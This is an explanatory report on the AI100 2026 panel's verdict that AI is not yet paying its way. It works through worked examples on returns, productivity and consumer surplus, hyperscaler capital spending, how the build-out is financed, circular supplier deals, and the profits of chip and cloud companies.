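# The AI100 2026 report's finding that AI is not yet paying its way

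## What is the AI100 report, and what would it mean for AI to pay its way?

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, is a Stanford University project in which a panel of experts assesses artificial intelligence (AI) every five years. Its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. The subtitle, *The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI*, refers to the years since 2021, when generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or computer code on request) moved from the laboratory into daily use. Scaling, the practice of building AI models with ever more computing power and data, drove most of that progress, and it is expensive. The panel's verdict on the return from this spending was that "AI is not yet paying its way". Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, gives two reasons for the verdict: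 AI's economic effect is visible neither in macroeconomic data (the statistics of whole economies) nor in companies' returns.

"Paying its way" is an everyday phrase, not an economic term. An investor in data centres, a manager who buys AI software and a finance minister could each mean something different by it. How much weight the finding deserves therefore depends partly on who made it and partly on what they meant by the phrase.

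### How AI100 works

AI100 grew out of a smaller panel on the long-term future of AI, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran in 2008 and 2009. According to AI100, the questions proved too large for a single study, and the computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed a century-long programme instead. Stanford accepted the proposal in 2014, and its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI) now administers the project.

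A standing committee oversees AI100 between reports and sets the questions each report answers. Its rotating members come from computer science, sociology, ethics, economics and other fields, and its chair is Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. Every five years, the committee recruits a study panel of researchers who build AI systems or study their effects on society, and the panel writes the report.

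Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the first panel, which published its report in 2016. The report covered AI in cities, including transport, healthcare, education and public safety, according to Moody College of Communication's *UT Austin assistant professor appointed to expert panel on artificial intelligence*. The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021) describes how Finland's prime minister invited Stone to discuss the report.

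The second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, followed in September 2021 and set the present format. Stanford HAI's *New Report Assesses Progress and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a panel of 17, led by Michael Littman of Brown University, that answered 14 broad questions from the standing committee. By Littman's count, almost half the panelists were social scientists. The questions listed in AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) 2021 report released* (2021) include how far researchers have come in understanding human intelligence, what the prospects are for more general AI, and how governments should act to see that people develop and use AI responsibly. Stone, by then chair of the standing committee, expected later panels to return to the same questions every five years, so that each report could show what had changed since the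 last.

The 2026 panel kept to that plan. It answered 12 standing questions, added two "deep dives", and reviewed the 2021 predictions. The review did not reflect well on the field. Stanford HAI, in its notice of a talk on the report (*AI100*, 2026), said the talk would discuss why AI insiders had underestimated how far they could scale the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models.

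Stone's case for AI100 in 2021 was that it is written by insiders, people whose main work is to create AI or study its influence. Insiders misjudged the technology even though they know it well, and most of them don't have that advantage in the economics of AI.

### Who sat on the panel

Twelve people wrote the 2026 report. Michael Wooldridge, professor of the foundations of artificial intelligence at Oxford, chaired the group. He studies systems of many interacting AI agents. Constantin also names Peter Norvig, a computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook; Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia who also writes on AI ethics; and Sara Hooker, who works on machine learning. Winter (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream*, names three more members, all based in Germany. Lucie Flek of the University of Bonn and Iryna Gurevych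 of the Technical University of Darmstadt study how computers process human language, and Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development studies how people and machines behave together.

An eighth seat on the 2026 panel went to the winner of an essay competition for early-career scholars. AI100 received 54 essays on its earlier reports and the future of AI, and the standing committee chose the one by Samantha Shorey, who teaches communication studies at the University of Texas at Austin.

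None of these eight is an economist, though the panel had four other members. Economics is represented on the standing committee, which writes the questions. The finding that AI is not yet paying its way is therefore best read as the considered opinion of people who know AI well and draw on other people's economic research, and it deserves about as much weight as that research.

### The AI Index is a different publication

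Stanford HAI also publishes the AI Index, which is easy to confuse with AI100. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reports that the Index began in 2017 as an offshoot of AI100. Its purpose is to supply data, and its staff track, collate and chart figures from many sources and publish them every year. The latest edition, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), has nine chapters, including one on the economy.

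The Index reports how much companies invested last year and what share of them use AI, while AI100 asks its panel to judge whether the money was well spent. The Index comes out every year, so it can be corrected within twelve months, but a panel's opinion stands for five years. The 2026 panel itself warned that events would overtake its report before anyone read it.

The two projects share some people, including Toby Walsh of the 2026 panel, whom Stanford HAI lists as a member of the Index's steering committee. Yolanda Gil and Ray Perrault chair that committee, which does include an economist, Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and has written a good deal on technology and productivity. In its introduction to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the committee acknowledges gaps in measurement and remarks that what nobody can yet measure matters as much as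 what people can. The gaps are large for the question of whether AI pays its way.

### Four meanings of "paying its way"

"Paying its way" can mean that the companies that sell AI earn back what they invest in it, or that the companies that use it gain more than they spend. It can also mean that the economy produces more per hour of work, or that society gains more than it gives up, counting both benefits that nobody pays for and costs that fall on third parties.

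The answers can differ widely. Suppose, for example, that a company sells an AI tool to 1,000 bookkeeping firms for $5,000 a year each, so its revenue is $5 million a year.

To run the tool, the company first buys servers for $12 million. Spending on assets that last for years is called capital expenditure. Accountants spread it over the asset's expected life instead of subtracting it all from profit at once, and the yearly charge for the asset's wear or ageing is called depreciation. If the servers last four years, depreciation is $3 million a year. Electricity and staff cost another $4 million a year, bringing yearly costs to $7 million. The company takes in $5 million a year, so it loses $2 million.

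Over the four years, the seller puts $28 million into the tool and gets back $20 million, a loss of $8 million. Return on investment is the gain from a spending decision, after its costs, as a share of the money put in. Here it is minus $8 million divided by $28 million, or about minus 29%, so the tool does not pay its way for its seller.

Depreciation makes such accounts harder to interpret. In the first year the seller pays out $16 million and receives $5 million, so its cash falls by $11 million, but its accounts show a loss of only $2 million. In each later year its cash rises by $1 million, but the accounts still show a loss of $2 million. The result also depends on a guess about how long the servers will last. If the accountants had assumed twelve years, depreciation would be $1 million a year and the accounts would show the tool breaking even on the same revenue.

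Before the tool arrived, each bookkeeping firm used 5,000 hours of labour a year at $40 an hour and charged its customers $250,000 in all. With the tool, a firm can keep the same books in 4,500 hours, saving $20,000 in wages for a fee of $5,000. The first firm to adopt it is therefore $15,000 a year better off, a return of 300% on the fee.

That does not last, because the other firms buy the tool too and compete for the same customers. They cut their prices until the customers get the whole $15,000, and each firm's return on the tool is zero. Yet no firm can afford to cancel it, since a firm without the tool would have the old costs at the new prices and be $15,000 a year worse off. If a researcher asked these firms whether AI had raised their profits, they would truthfully answer no, even though the tool does exactly what its seller promised.

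The economy does better. The firms now produce the same output in 4,500 hours instead of 5,000, so labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rises by 11%. Sales per hour rise only about 4%, from $50.00 to $52.22, because prices have fallen. Statisticians see the rest of the gain only after they correct for the change in prices.

Measured productivity can also rise without the country producing more. Output per hour in bookkeeping goes up whether or not the bookkeepers find something else to do with the hours saved, but national output grows only if they move to other productive work. The savings may also be far too small to notice in national figures. Together, the 1,000 firms save half a million hours a year, which is about three hours in every million worked in a country with 100 million workers who each put in 1,800 hours. A technology can therefore be well worth its cost to the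 people who use it but have no visible effect on macroeconomic data until a great many people use it.

The calculation for society as a whole adds up everyone's gains and losses. Customers gain consumer surplus, the value that users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. A business that would have paid $250 for its bookkeeping and now pays $235 gains $15 of surplus. People who neither sell, buy nor use the tool may also lose. Suppose the seller's data centre pollutes the air and raises electricity prices nearby, costing its neighbours $4 million a year.

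| Who | What changes in a year | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| The seller | $5 million in fees, less $7 million in costs | −$2 million |
| The bookkeeping firms | $20 million less in wages, but $5 million in fees and $15 million less from customers | 0 |
| The firms' customers | Cheaper bookkeeping | +$15 million |
| The data centre's neighbours | Pollution and dearer electricity | −$4 million |
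| Society | | +$9 million |

The seller loses money, the users break even, output per hour rises, and society gains overall. The gain to society is the least certain of these results. If the harm to the neighbours were $14 million instead of $4 million, the tool would make society worse off, but the accounts of the seller and the bookkeeping firms would be the same. The gain also assumes that the bookkeepers find other work at the same pay. If none of them found work, they would lose $20 million a year in wages, which is more than the whole gain.

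Real cases have costs and benefits of both kinds, and most are hard to price. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the strain that AI infrastructure puts on energy and fresh water supplies among the panel's main findings. Shorey argued in the winning essay that there is a less obvious cost to essential workers, who have to oversee the AI systems their employers bring in and fix the systems' mistakes, and who rarely get anything for the extra work. When they don't, the employer's accounts understate the system's cost. If their extra hours also go unrecorded, productivity figures will be too high.

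On the benefit side, much AI use is free. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 4 Economy* (2026) estimates that generative AI gave consumers in the United States a surplus of $172 billion a year by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier, and that the value to the median user tripled in that time. Consumer surplus is the value people get beyond what they pay, so none of it reaches the companies that make the tools. Gross domestic product, the usual measure of an economy's output, also mostly leaves it out, because it values goods and services at the prices people pay. The estimate is not a net figure for society, because it excludes AI's costs to anyone other than the user.

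The panel's two grounds, macroeconomic data and companies' returns, address only some of the senses in which AI could pay its way. Macroeconomic data help show whether the economy produces more per hour. "Companies' returns" might mean the returns of companies that sell AI or of those that buy it, and the bookkeeping example suggests that these can differ. Neither ground measures consumer surplus or harm to outsiders, so someone could accept what the panel said about both and still think that AI's benefits to society outweigh its harms, or the reverse.

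## What did the panel find, and on what evidence?

The panel concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way" in a passage about investment. According to Constantin, the panel observes that spending on data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms, and that one chipmaker, Nvidia, accounted for more than 15% of the US stock market's gains in 2025. But the panel could see no matching economic effect in either macroeconomic data or companies' returns, and it based its conclusion on that gap.

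Constantin quotes the panel's verdict but paraphrases the two grounds for it, so the phrase "companies' returns" is too weak a basis for deciding, for example, whether the panel meant companies that sell AI or companies that buy it. The sentence does not appear in Smith's list of the 12 key takeaways.

### The evidence for each ground

Constantin cites no study for either reason, and Smith's list of takeaways contains no economic figures. The Nvidia figure covers a year that ended more than ten months before the panel published its report, and it reflects investors' expectations rather than actual earnings from AI. Other research from 2026 allows a rough check of both reasons.

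Two other 2026 papers broadly support the panel's reading of the macroeconomic data. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by four US Federal Reserve staff economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth "appear to be small so far". The economists thought the recent pickup in productivity probably had causes that predated the spread of generative AI. They also found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, which would explain a small effect. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026, about five months before the panel's report came out. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, published one day before the report, the economist Furman (2026) thought he could see the beginnings of a productivity gain, but called the signs "debatable and not large".

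Both assessments are slightly weaker than the panel's, because they allow for a small effect that economists can argue about, while the panel found that the effect does not show up.

Taken literally, the first ground would also be false, because Furman finds that the AI boom has shown up clearly on the demand side of the American economy, as companies pay for data centres and shareholders spend some of their gains. A data centre counts towards national investment during construction, even if nobody ever uses it. The panel must therefore mean the supply side, the extra output that the country can produce because people use AI. The Federal Reserve economists and Furman broadly support that claim.

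The claim about companies' returns is harder to check, partly because returns can stay poor while a business grows very fast. In the economy chapter of its 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI reports that AI companies' revenue is rising at historically fast rates, while their computing costs and infrastructure spending are also reaching record levels. If a company's revenue doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion and its costs double from $15 billion to $30 billion, its loss also doubles, from $5 billion to $10 billion, and its return on spending stays at minus 33%.

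Companies that buy AI rarely report a separate return on it. The savings are spread over many departments, and competition can force companies to pass them on to customers before they show up as profit, as with the bookkeeping firms in the earlier example. A lack of visible returns among buyers is therefore weaker evidence than a lack among sellers, who know what they charged for the product.

### "Not visible" and "not worth the cost"

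Even if both grounds are true, they don't prove that AI costs more than it brings in. That conclusion follows only if we also assume that, if AI were paying its way, this would be visible in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. How plausible this assumption is depends largely on how much money is involved.

Suppose AI tools cost firms in a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the US economy, $40 billion a year and save them $60 billion, a return of 50%. The saving equals 0.2% of output. If firms took two years to reach it, it would add about 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth in each year. American productivity growth often changes by a full percentage point from one year to the next for unrelated reasons, so economists would have little chance of detecting the saving.

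If the tools instead saved only $20 billion, the firms would lose half their investment, but the national figures would look much the same. Macroeconomic data therefore cannot show whether an investment of this size paid off.

The premise becomes more plausible as spending grows. If AI cost the same economy $600 billion a year, it would have to produce gains of 2% of output to break even. Spread over four years, gains of that size would add half a percentage point to annual productivity growth. Economists would probably notice that rise, even if they disputed its cause, so its absence would be evidence that AI was not breaking even.

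Even then, the evidence would have gaps. A data centre that is still under construction cannot have earned anything yet. American companies also sell AI abroad, so some of the benefits of American investment appear in other countries' statistics. The consumer surplus that Stanford HAI estimates, equal to almost 0.6% of output in this example, would mostly not appear in either of the places the panel looked.

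The words "not yet" leave open whether AI will eventually pay its way, and some of the takeaways suggest that the panel expects larger effects. In the second, it compares AI to the World Wide Web and describes it as already transforming the creative industries, mathematics and software development. In a longer version in the German press release, idw's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026), the panel adds that technology upended journalism, music and retail over the past 30 years, and expects that other fields whose members think they are immune will soon change fundamentally too.

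The panel holds that AI is transforming whole industries and that its economic impact is invisible. Both can be true, because a technology can disrupt an industry without making it more profitable. When music moved online, listeners got far more of it for less money, while record companies lost much of their income for years. The three fields the panel names are also a modest part of the economy, and one of them, mathematics, produces little that is sold. In science, according to idw's longer wording of the third takeaway, AI is shortening work that once took years to months or weeks, but the gain may take years to appear in a company's accounts. A laboratory that finds a promising drug sooner, for example, still has to test it before anyone can buy it.

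### The fourth takeaway

The panel's fourth takeaway comes closest to the finding that AI is not yet paying its way. In it, the panel calls capital investment in AI infrastructure "unprecedented in scale and speed" and says it is "propping up parts of the U.S. economy", dominating capital markets and "fueling fears of a financial bubble". The panel also mentions the strain on energy and fresh water.

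This statement is about the size of the spending and its side effects, not revenue, profit or productivity, so it could be true whether or not AI pays its way. The panel reports that people fear a bubble but does not assert that there is one.

A bubble and a poor present return are different problems. In a bubble, asset prices and investment depend on future profits that the assets are unlikely to earn. Suppose investors buy a data centre expecting losses for three years and good profits for the next seven. If they are right, the data centre is not paying its way in its second year, but nobody has overpaid. Conversely, an AI company might earn a healthy profit today, but if its share price depends on profits growing tenfold, its shareholders could lose most of their money. Evidence that AI is not yet paying its way therefore supports the fear of a bubble only if investors were counting on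 earlier returns, or if the delay is a sign that the later returns won't come.

The fourth takeaway also helps clarify the first ground. If investment in AI is propping up parts of the American economy, then AI already affects macroeconomic data. The takeaway and the first ground are compatible only if the panel distinguishes spending on building AI, which adds to demand now, from what people gain by using it. This makes the present growth less reassuring than it looks, since the spending that supports it can stop if the gains from use do not arrive.

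### Scaling and the cost of future models

Whether AI comes to pay its way depends on costs as well as benefits, and the panel expects the costs to change. In its first takeaway, the panel credits scaling with the chief advances in generative AI over the past five years, but finds that this approach is "running into data and compute constraints". Constantin explains that new, high-quality data is running short and that compute, or computing power, costs too much for frontier models, the most capable of their time.

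The two constraints are connected. Developers begin with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. More computing power helps most when there is more text to learn from, and the supply of good text is limited by how fast people write it. Synthetic data, which is text that AI models generate to train other models, might ease the shortage, but the research chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports that it is still not replacing real data in pre-training.

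The cost problem comes from diminishing returns. Researchers have found that a model's errors tend to fall by a roughly constant percentage each time developers multiply the computing power by the same factor, provided they also enlarge the model and its training data. Suppose every tenfold increase removes 10% of the errors. Going from a $10 million training run to a $100 million one then costs an extra $90 million and cuts the errors from 100 to 90. The next step, from 90 to 81, costs an extra $900 million. Cheaper chips and better methods reduce these sums, but each improvement still costs far more than the one before.

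The AI Index chapter also reports that the computing power used in training has continued to rise, so scaling has not stopped. Constantin's headline describes scaling as "running out of road", which goes further than the panel's takeaway that the frontier is shifting. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. Reasoning models work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer, which takes extra computing power at inference, when a trained model is answering requests.

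The shift would change the kind of cost that a seller has to recover. Training is a fixed cost: the developer pays it once, however many people use the model. Inference costs money with every answer. If electricity, chips and everything else are included, then

average cost per answer = (training cost ÷ number of answers) + inference cost per answer.

For example, a large model might cost $1 billion to train and half a cent per answer to run. A smaller reasoning model might cost $300 million to train but 2 cents per answer, because it computes for longer.

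| Answers over the model's life | Large model, cost per answer | Smaller reasoning model, cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10.5 cents | 5 cents |
| 100 billion | 1.5 cents | 2.3 cents |

The smaller reasoning model is cheaper until each model has given about 47 billion answers, and its developer risks less money before knowing whether customers will come. With heavier use, the large model becomes cheaper because its main expense is spread over more answers, while the reasoning model always costs at least 2 cents per answer.

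A seller that charges for each answer can pass on the cost of longer reasoning, but one that charges a flat monthly fee may lose money on its heaviest users. Better algorithms help in both cases because they can lower the cost of training and inference.

Whether AI becomes more profitable depends on whether efficiency improves faster than the amount of reasoning per answer grows, and on how much more customers will pay for better answers. The panel's forecast does not settle this. Smaller models might not reduce the number of data centres either, because inference also needs chips and electricity, and many more people may use the models.

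### Evidence on work, and the age of the finding

Lower wage bills are one of the main ways AI could pay off for the companies that use it, so studies of employment could show returns, but the panel is cautious about them. Stanford HAI's notice of Wooldridge's talk on the report refers to "the contested evidence on AI's effects on work", and Carollo and colleagues describe the effects on the labour market as small and somewhat mixed.

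Even if the studies agreed, they could not show by themselves whether AI pays for itself. A company that replaces ten clerks with software saves nothing if the software costs as much as their wages. A company that keeps all ten may still have gained if they now do twice the work.

According to Constantin, the panel told readers in its last takeaway, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it." In Smith's shorter version of that takeaway, the panel says that few people predicted where AI would be today, and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the current pace continues.

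The warning applies more to some parts of the finding than to others. Companies report their results every quarter, and a business whose revenue is growing at record speed can look different after two or three reports. National productivity figures change more slowly and are so noisy that economists need several years of data to identify a trend. A study largely complete in June, like the one by the Federal Reserve economists, can describe the economy only up to about the first half of 2026. If the panel relied on evidence of similar age, its "not yet" refers to a date at least several months before November.

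## How much is being spent on AI, and where does the money come from?

A few very large cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, build most of the world's AI data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spend the most. They publish their capital expenditure every quarter, so the cost of the AI boom is much easier to establish than its benefits. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) totals these figures at more than $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier.

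| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Change in a year | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | +114% | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | about +30% | over $140 billion | $170 billion |
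| Total | over $210 billion | +84% | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's quarterly figures in the table are the total minus the other three companies' figures. The January forecast for Microsoft is Fitzgerald's estimate.

### Capital expenditure from 2025 to 2027

The four companies spent roughly $400 billion in 2025, an estimate based on growth rates. Fitzgerald's figures imply about $114 billion for the third quarter of 2025. 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), a machine-written item on a Chinese financial news site, gives $165.1 billion for the second quarter of 2026, up 87%, which implies about $88 billion for the second quarter of 2025. If spending rose fairly steadily, the second and third quarters made up about half of the year's spending. The total for 2024 was about $250 billion, so spending grew by about 60% in 2025. It should grow by about 80% in 2026.

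The four companies' spending forecast for 2026 has slipped slightly since July. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. To meet their forecasts, the four companies still have to spend more than $200 billion in the fourth quarter.

The guidance for 2027 does not include figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects its capital expenditure to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks combined spending is likely to reach $1 trillion, which would be growth of about 37%, less than half the 2026 rate.

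Not all of this money goes into AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion in spending in the third quarter. But the total leaves out other builders, such as Oracle, and the data centres that investors build for the four companies to rent.

### Why the published totals differ

Stanford HAI's AI Index puts global corporate investment in AI at $581.69 billion in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure. This total counts money that flows into AI companies through private funding rounds, mergers and acquisitions, purchases of minority stakes, and public share offerings. It is not comparable to the hyperscalers' capital expenditure, because it excludes spending such as the cost of a data centre that Amazon builds with its own cash. Mergers and acquisitions, which are counted at their full price, made up about $214 billion of the total,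 although that money goes to the acquired companies' previous owners and the deals create no new equipment.

Adding such totals together counts some money more than once. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, raised $40 billion in March 2025, which counts as private investment. Suppose it pays $10 billion of that to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company spends it all on servers, including $7 billion for chips. The same money then appears as $10 billion of private investment, $10 billion of capital expenditure and $7 billion of chip sales. Adding the three would give $27 billion, even though they all trace back to the same $10 billion.

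The largest totals are for promised future spending. 金融界 puts the future commitments of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at more than $3 trillion, including over $800 billion for Meta. Alphabet itself reported $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of other obligations, mainly leases that have yet to begin. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that these commitments extend past 2031. As they fall due, they become capital expenditure, rent and electricity bills, so they overlap with the yearly figures for the same companies.

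An announcement of 15 November 2026 on Stanford HAI's *Economy, Markets* page puts AI investment above $1 trillion but does not define the total. It may be the total for a single year, which would be over 70% more than the 2025 figure, or a broader count that includes some capital expenditure. It cannot be a running sum of the deals in the AI Index since 2013, because that sum passed $1 trillion in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's yearly figures.

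In the same AI Index chapter, Stanford HAI almost certainly overstates Google's capital expenditure for 2025, which it puts at more than $150 billion. Google's results imply about $24 billion for the third quarter of that year, and the company spent $132 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after its quarterly spending had doubled.

### Fibre, railways and the size of the economy

The panel compares the AI boom with the internet build-out of the late 1990s, when companies laid fibre-optic cable and built data centres. It estimates that today's data-centre investment is roughly three times as large as that build-out, after adjusting for inflation.

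A rough check supports the panel's comparison, at least for 2026. American telecom companies invested roughly $120 billion in 2000, their peak year, which is about $230 billion today after adjusting for consumer prices. The four hyperscalers spent less than twice that amount in 2025, but they plan to spend slightly more than three times that amount in 2026. The comparison is inexact because the hyperscalers build worldwide, while the telecom figure includes ordinary telephone networks and leaves out data centres that other companies built.

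The economy has also grown since 2000, so the difference is smaller as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). Telecom investment was about 1.2% of American GDP in 2000. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 equals 2% to 2.5%, about twice that share.

Comparisons with the railways depend more on forecasts. Barber (2026), in *The $10 Trillion AI Bet*, reports an estimate by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia University, that investment in AI infrastructure could total $10.3 trillion from 2025 through 2032. That would average 3.63% of American GDP a year, a larger share than the country devoted to its canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecom booms. But most of this money has yet to be spent. The four hyperscalers will have spent about $1.1 trillion by the end of 2026. Even if everyone else together spent half that amount, reaching the estimate would require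 an average of about $1.4 trillion a year from 2027 through 2032, nearly twice what the four plan to spend in 2026.

AI equipment also wears out or becomes obsolete sooner. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a private research note, finds that short-lived hardware makes up a larger share of the cost today than in the fibre boom. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. A company that spends $6 billion on such equipment uses up $1 billion of it a year. If it spent the same amount on cables that lasted 30 years, it would use up $200 million a year. The hyperscalers will therefore have to replace much of what they are buying now within a decade to keep the same capacity.

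### How companies pay for it

The simplest source of money is a company's existing business. Free cash flow is the cash the business brings in minus capital expenditure. While it stays positive, a company can build without borrowing. Fitzgerald calculates that the four hyperscalers' combined free cash flow fell from $209.1 billion to $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026. The four still covered their building costs over the full twelve months, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not in the third quarter.

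Alphabet is very profitable, but its capital expenditure equalled 121% of the cash from its operations, according to Rijo (2026) in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Profit remained high because the cost of new servers reduces it only gradually, through depreciation. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes, which are a form of bond, and $12.4 billion of stock. Besides spending on AI data centres, a European Commission fine and a large purchase of inventory for its chip business reduced free cash flow.

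Legal settlements, as well as AI spending, are putting pressure on Meta's free cash flow, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company plans to raise cash with a new class of non-voting stock.

Companies can raise money without selling shares by selling bonds. The buyer of a bond lends the company money, receives interest and gets the loan back on a fixed date. The panel puts AI-related corporate bond debt at over $500 billion by mid-2026.

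How much of the build-out depends on debt is uncertain. *The economics of the AI boom*, an independent research page, puts the cost of the 2026 build-out at about $786 billion and estimates that companies' own cash covers about 60% of it, compared with nearly all in 2023. The rest comes from bonds ($175 billion, a Bank of America forecast) and other outside finance (about $140 billion). If companies borrowed $80 billion more through bonds than forecast for the same build-out, the share covered by their own cash would fall by about ten percentage points.

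Private credit, which is lending by investment firms instead of banks or the bond market, often reaches data centres through leases. Michigan Public (2025) describes how Meta used one in Louisiana. Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital funded a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, for the data centre, and Blue Owl borrowed $27 billion to build it. Meta owns 20% of the vehicle and gets all the computing power. Meta's lease payments back the debt, but the debt doesn't appear on its balance sheet.

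Lenders generally charge more for a loan of this kind than for a large company's own bonds. One extra percentage point of interest on $27 billion costs $270 million a year. In return, Meta reports less debt and less capital expenditure. Fitzgerald adds that the projects in Louisiana and a similar one in Texas should cost $41 billion, of which Meta has agreed to invest 20%. Meta will record the other $33 billion or so gradually, as the cost of leases that begin in 2028 and 2029.

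Smaller companies pay much more to borrow. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 96% of the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, carries 7% interest because most of its customers have top credit ratings. Investors now want 15% to 16% to buy the company's plain bonds, which pay for its next data centres. On $1 billion of debt, the difference is at least $80 million a year in interest.

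The need for outside money may keep growing. INET's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, an article by critics of the boom, cites a JPMorgan Chase forecast that data centres built from 2026 to 2030 will cost $5 trillion to $7 trillion. The bank expected funding needs of about $700 billion in 2026, close to what has happened, and thought that cash flow and bonds from financially strong companies could cover them. It expected needs above $1.4 trillion in 2030, more than those sources could supply. According to IEEE ComSoc's *AI is more than a bubble; it’s a data center debt bomb* (2025), the rest could come from riskier bonds, private credit, governments and up to $40 billion a year of securitisations, in which a company sells investors the right to income from its data centres.

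### When a supplier funds its customer

Some suppliers also invest in the companies that buy from them. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chipmaker can report $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of gross profit. But the $10 billion it received was its own money, so it has $3 billion less cash than before and has in effect exchanged chips for shares. This can be a good deal if the developer later finds enough paying customers. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses the value of its shares and a major buyer at the same time.

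The largest AI projects have such ties. Stanford HAI's timeline for 2025 begins with Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and the investors SoftBank and MGX to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres by 2029, with support from Nvidia. In September, OpenAI signed a $300 billion contract for computing capacity from Oracle, making Oracle its supplier as well as its partner. Later that month, Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems.

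OpenAI's contract with Oracle runs for five years from 2027 and averages $60 billion a year. *AI bubble*, an encyclopedia article, puts OpenAI's revenue at $13 billion when the company made its spending plans. Unless that revenue grew several-fold, OpenAI would need investors' money to pay Oracle, and some of those investors might be its own suppliers. Such circular deals make it harder to tell how much of the demand for chips and data centres comes from people who pay to use AI.

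### Costs for everyone else

Some of the cost falls on people who have no part in these deals. If the computing equipment in a very large data centre drew 1,000 megawatts all year, it would use about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes, not counting cooling. Electricity companies need new power plants and lines to serve such customers, and they may pass part of the cost on to other households and businesses. Many data centres also cool their equipment by evaporating fresh water, so in dry areas they can compete with farms and towns for it.

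The panel notes a growing backlash against data-centre construction in the United States. Constantin reports that in early November 2026 American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. These votes suggest that many neighbours expect to lose more than they gain from the projects, but they don't measure national opinion, since a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where a project already has determined opponents.

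People around the world also pay more for phones and computers because AI companies are competing for the memory chips these devices need. Part of the price increase is a transfer from buyers to memory makers rather than a loss to society as a whole, but people who can no longer afford a phone lose out.

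## Are the companies that build and sell AI earning back what they spend?

Money paid for AI passes through several companies. A law firm pays a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI to use its models, the developer pays a cloud company for computing power, and the cloud company buys chips from Nvidia or another maker. So far the chip makers have earned large profits. The developers and the data-centre owners can recover their investment only if their income holds up, and in most cases grows, for years.

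### Chip makers and cloud companies

Nvidia made a net profit of about $120 billion on revenue of about $216 billion in its financial year to January 2026, or 56 cents on every dollar of sales. It keeps that money even if its customers' data centres never make a profit, although its future sales depend on those data centres.

Cloud companies have to recover what they spend on AI chips, but the largest operators of data centers disclose little about how much AI brings in. Microsoft said in January 2025 that its AI revenue was running at $13 billion a year, but most cloud figures mix AI with ordinary storage and computing. Amazon's cloud division, for example, made an operating profit of $45.6 billion on sales of $128.7 billion in 2025, but its accounts don't show how much of that came from AI. (Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including depreciation but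 not interest or tax.) Google and Meta use many of their chips to improve their own search results and advertising, so part of their return appears as advertising revenue.

The customers' accounts are more informative. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, which would be roughly $16 billion from a single customer. Some sellers of computing power already make money from it. SpaceX, one of Anthropic's suppliers, has made its first profit as a public company, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes to the company's AI business.

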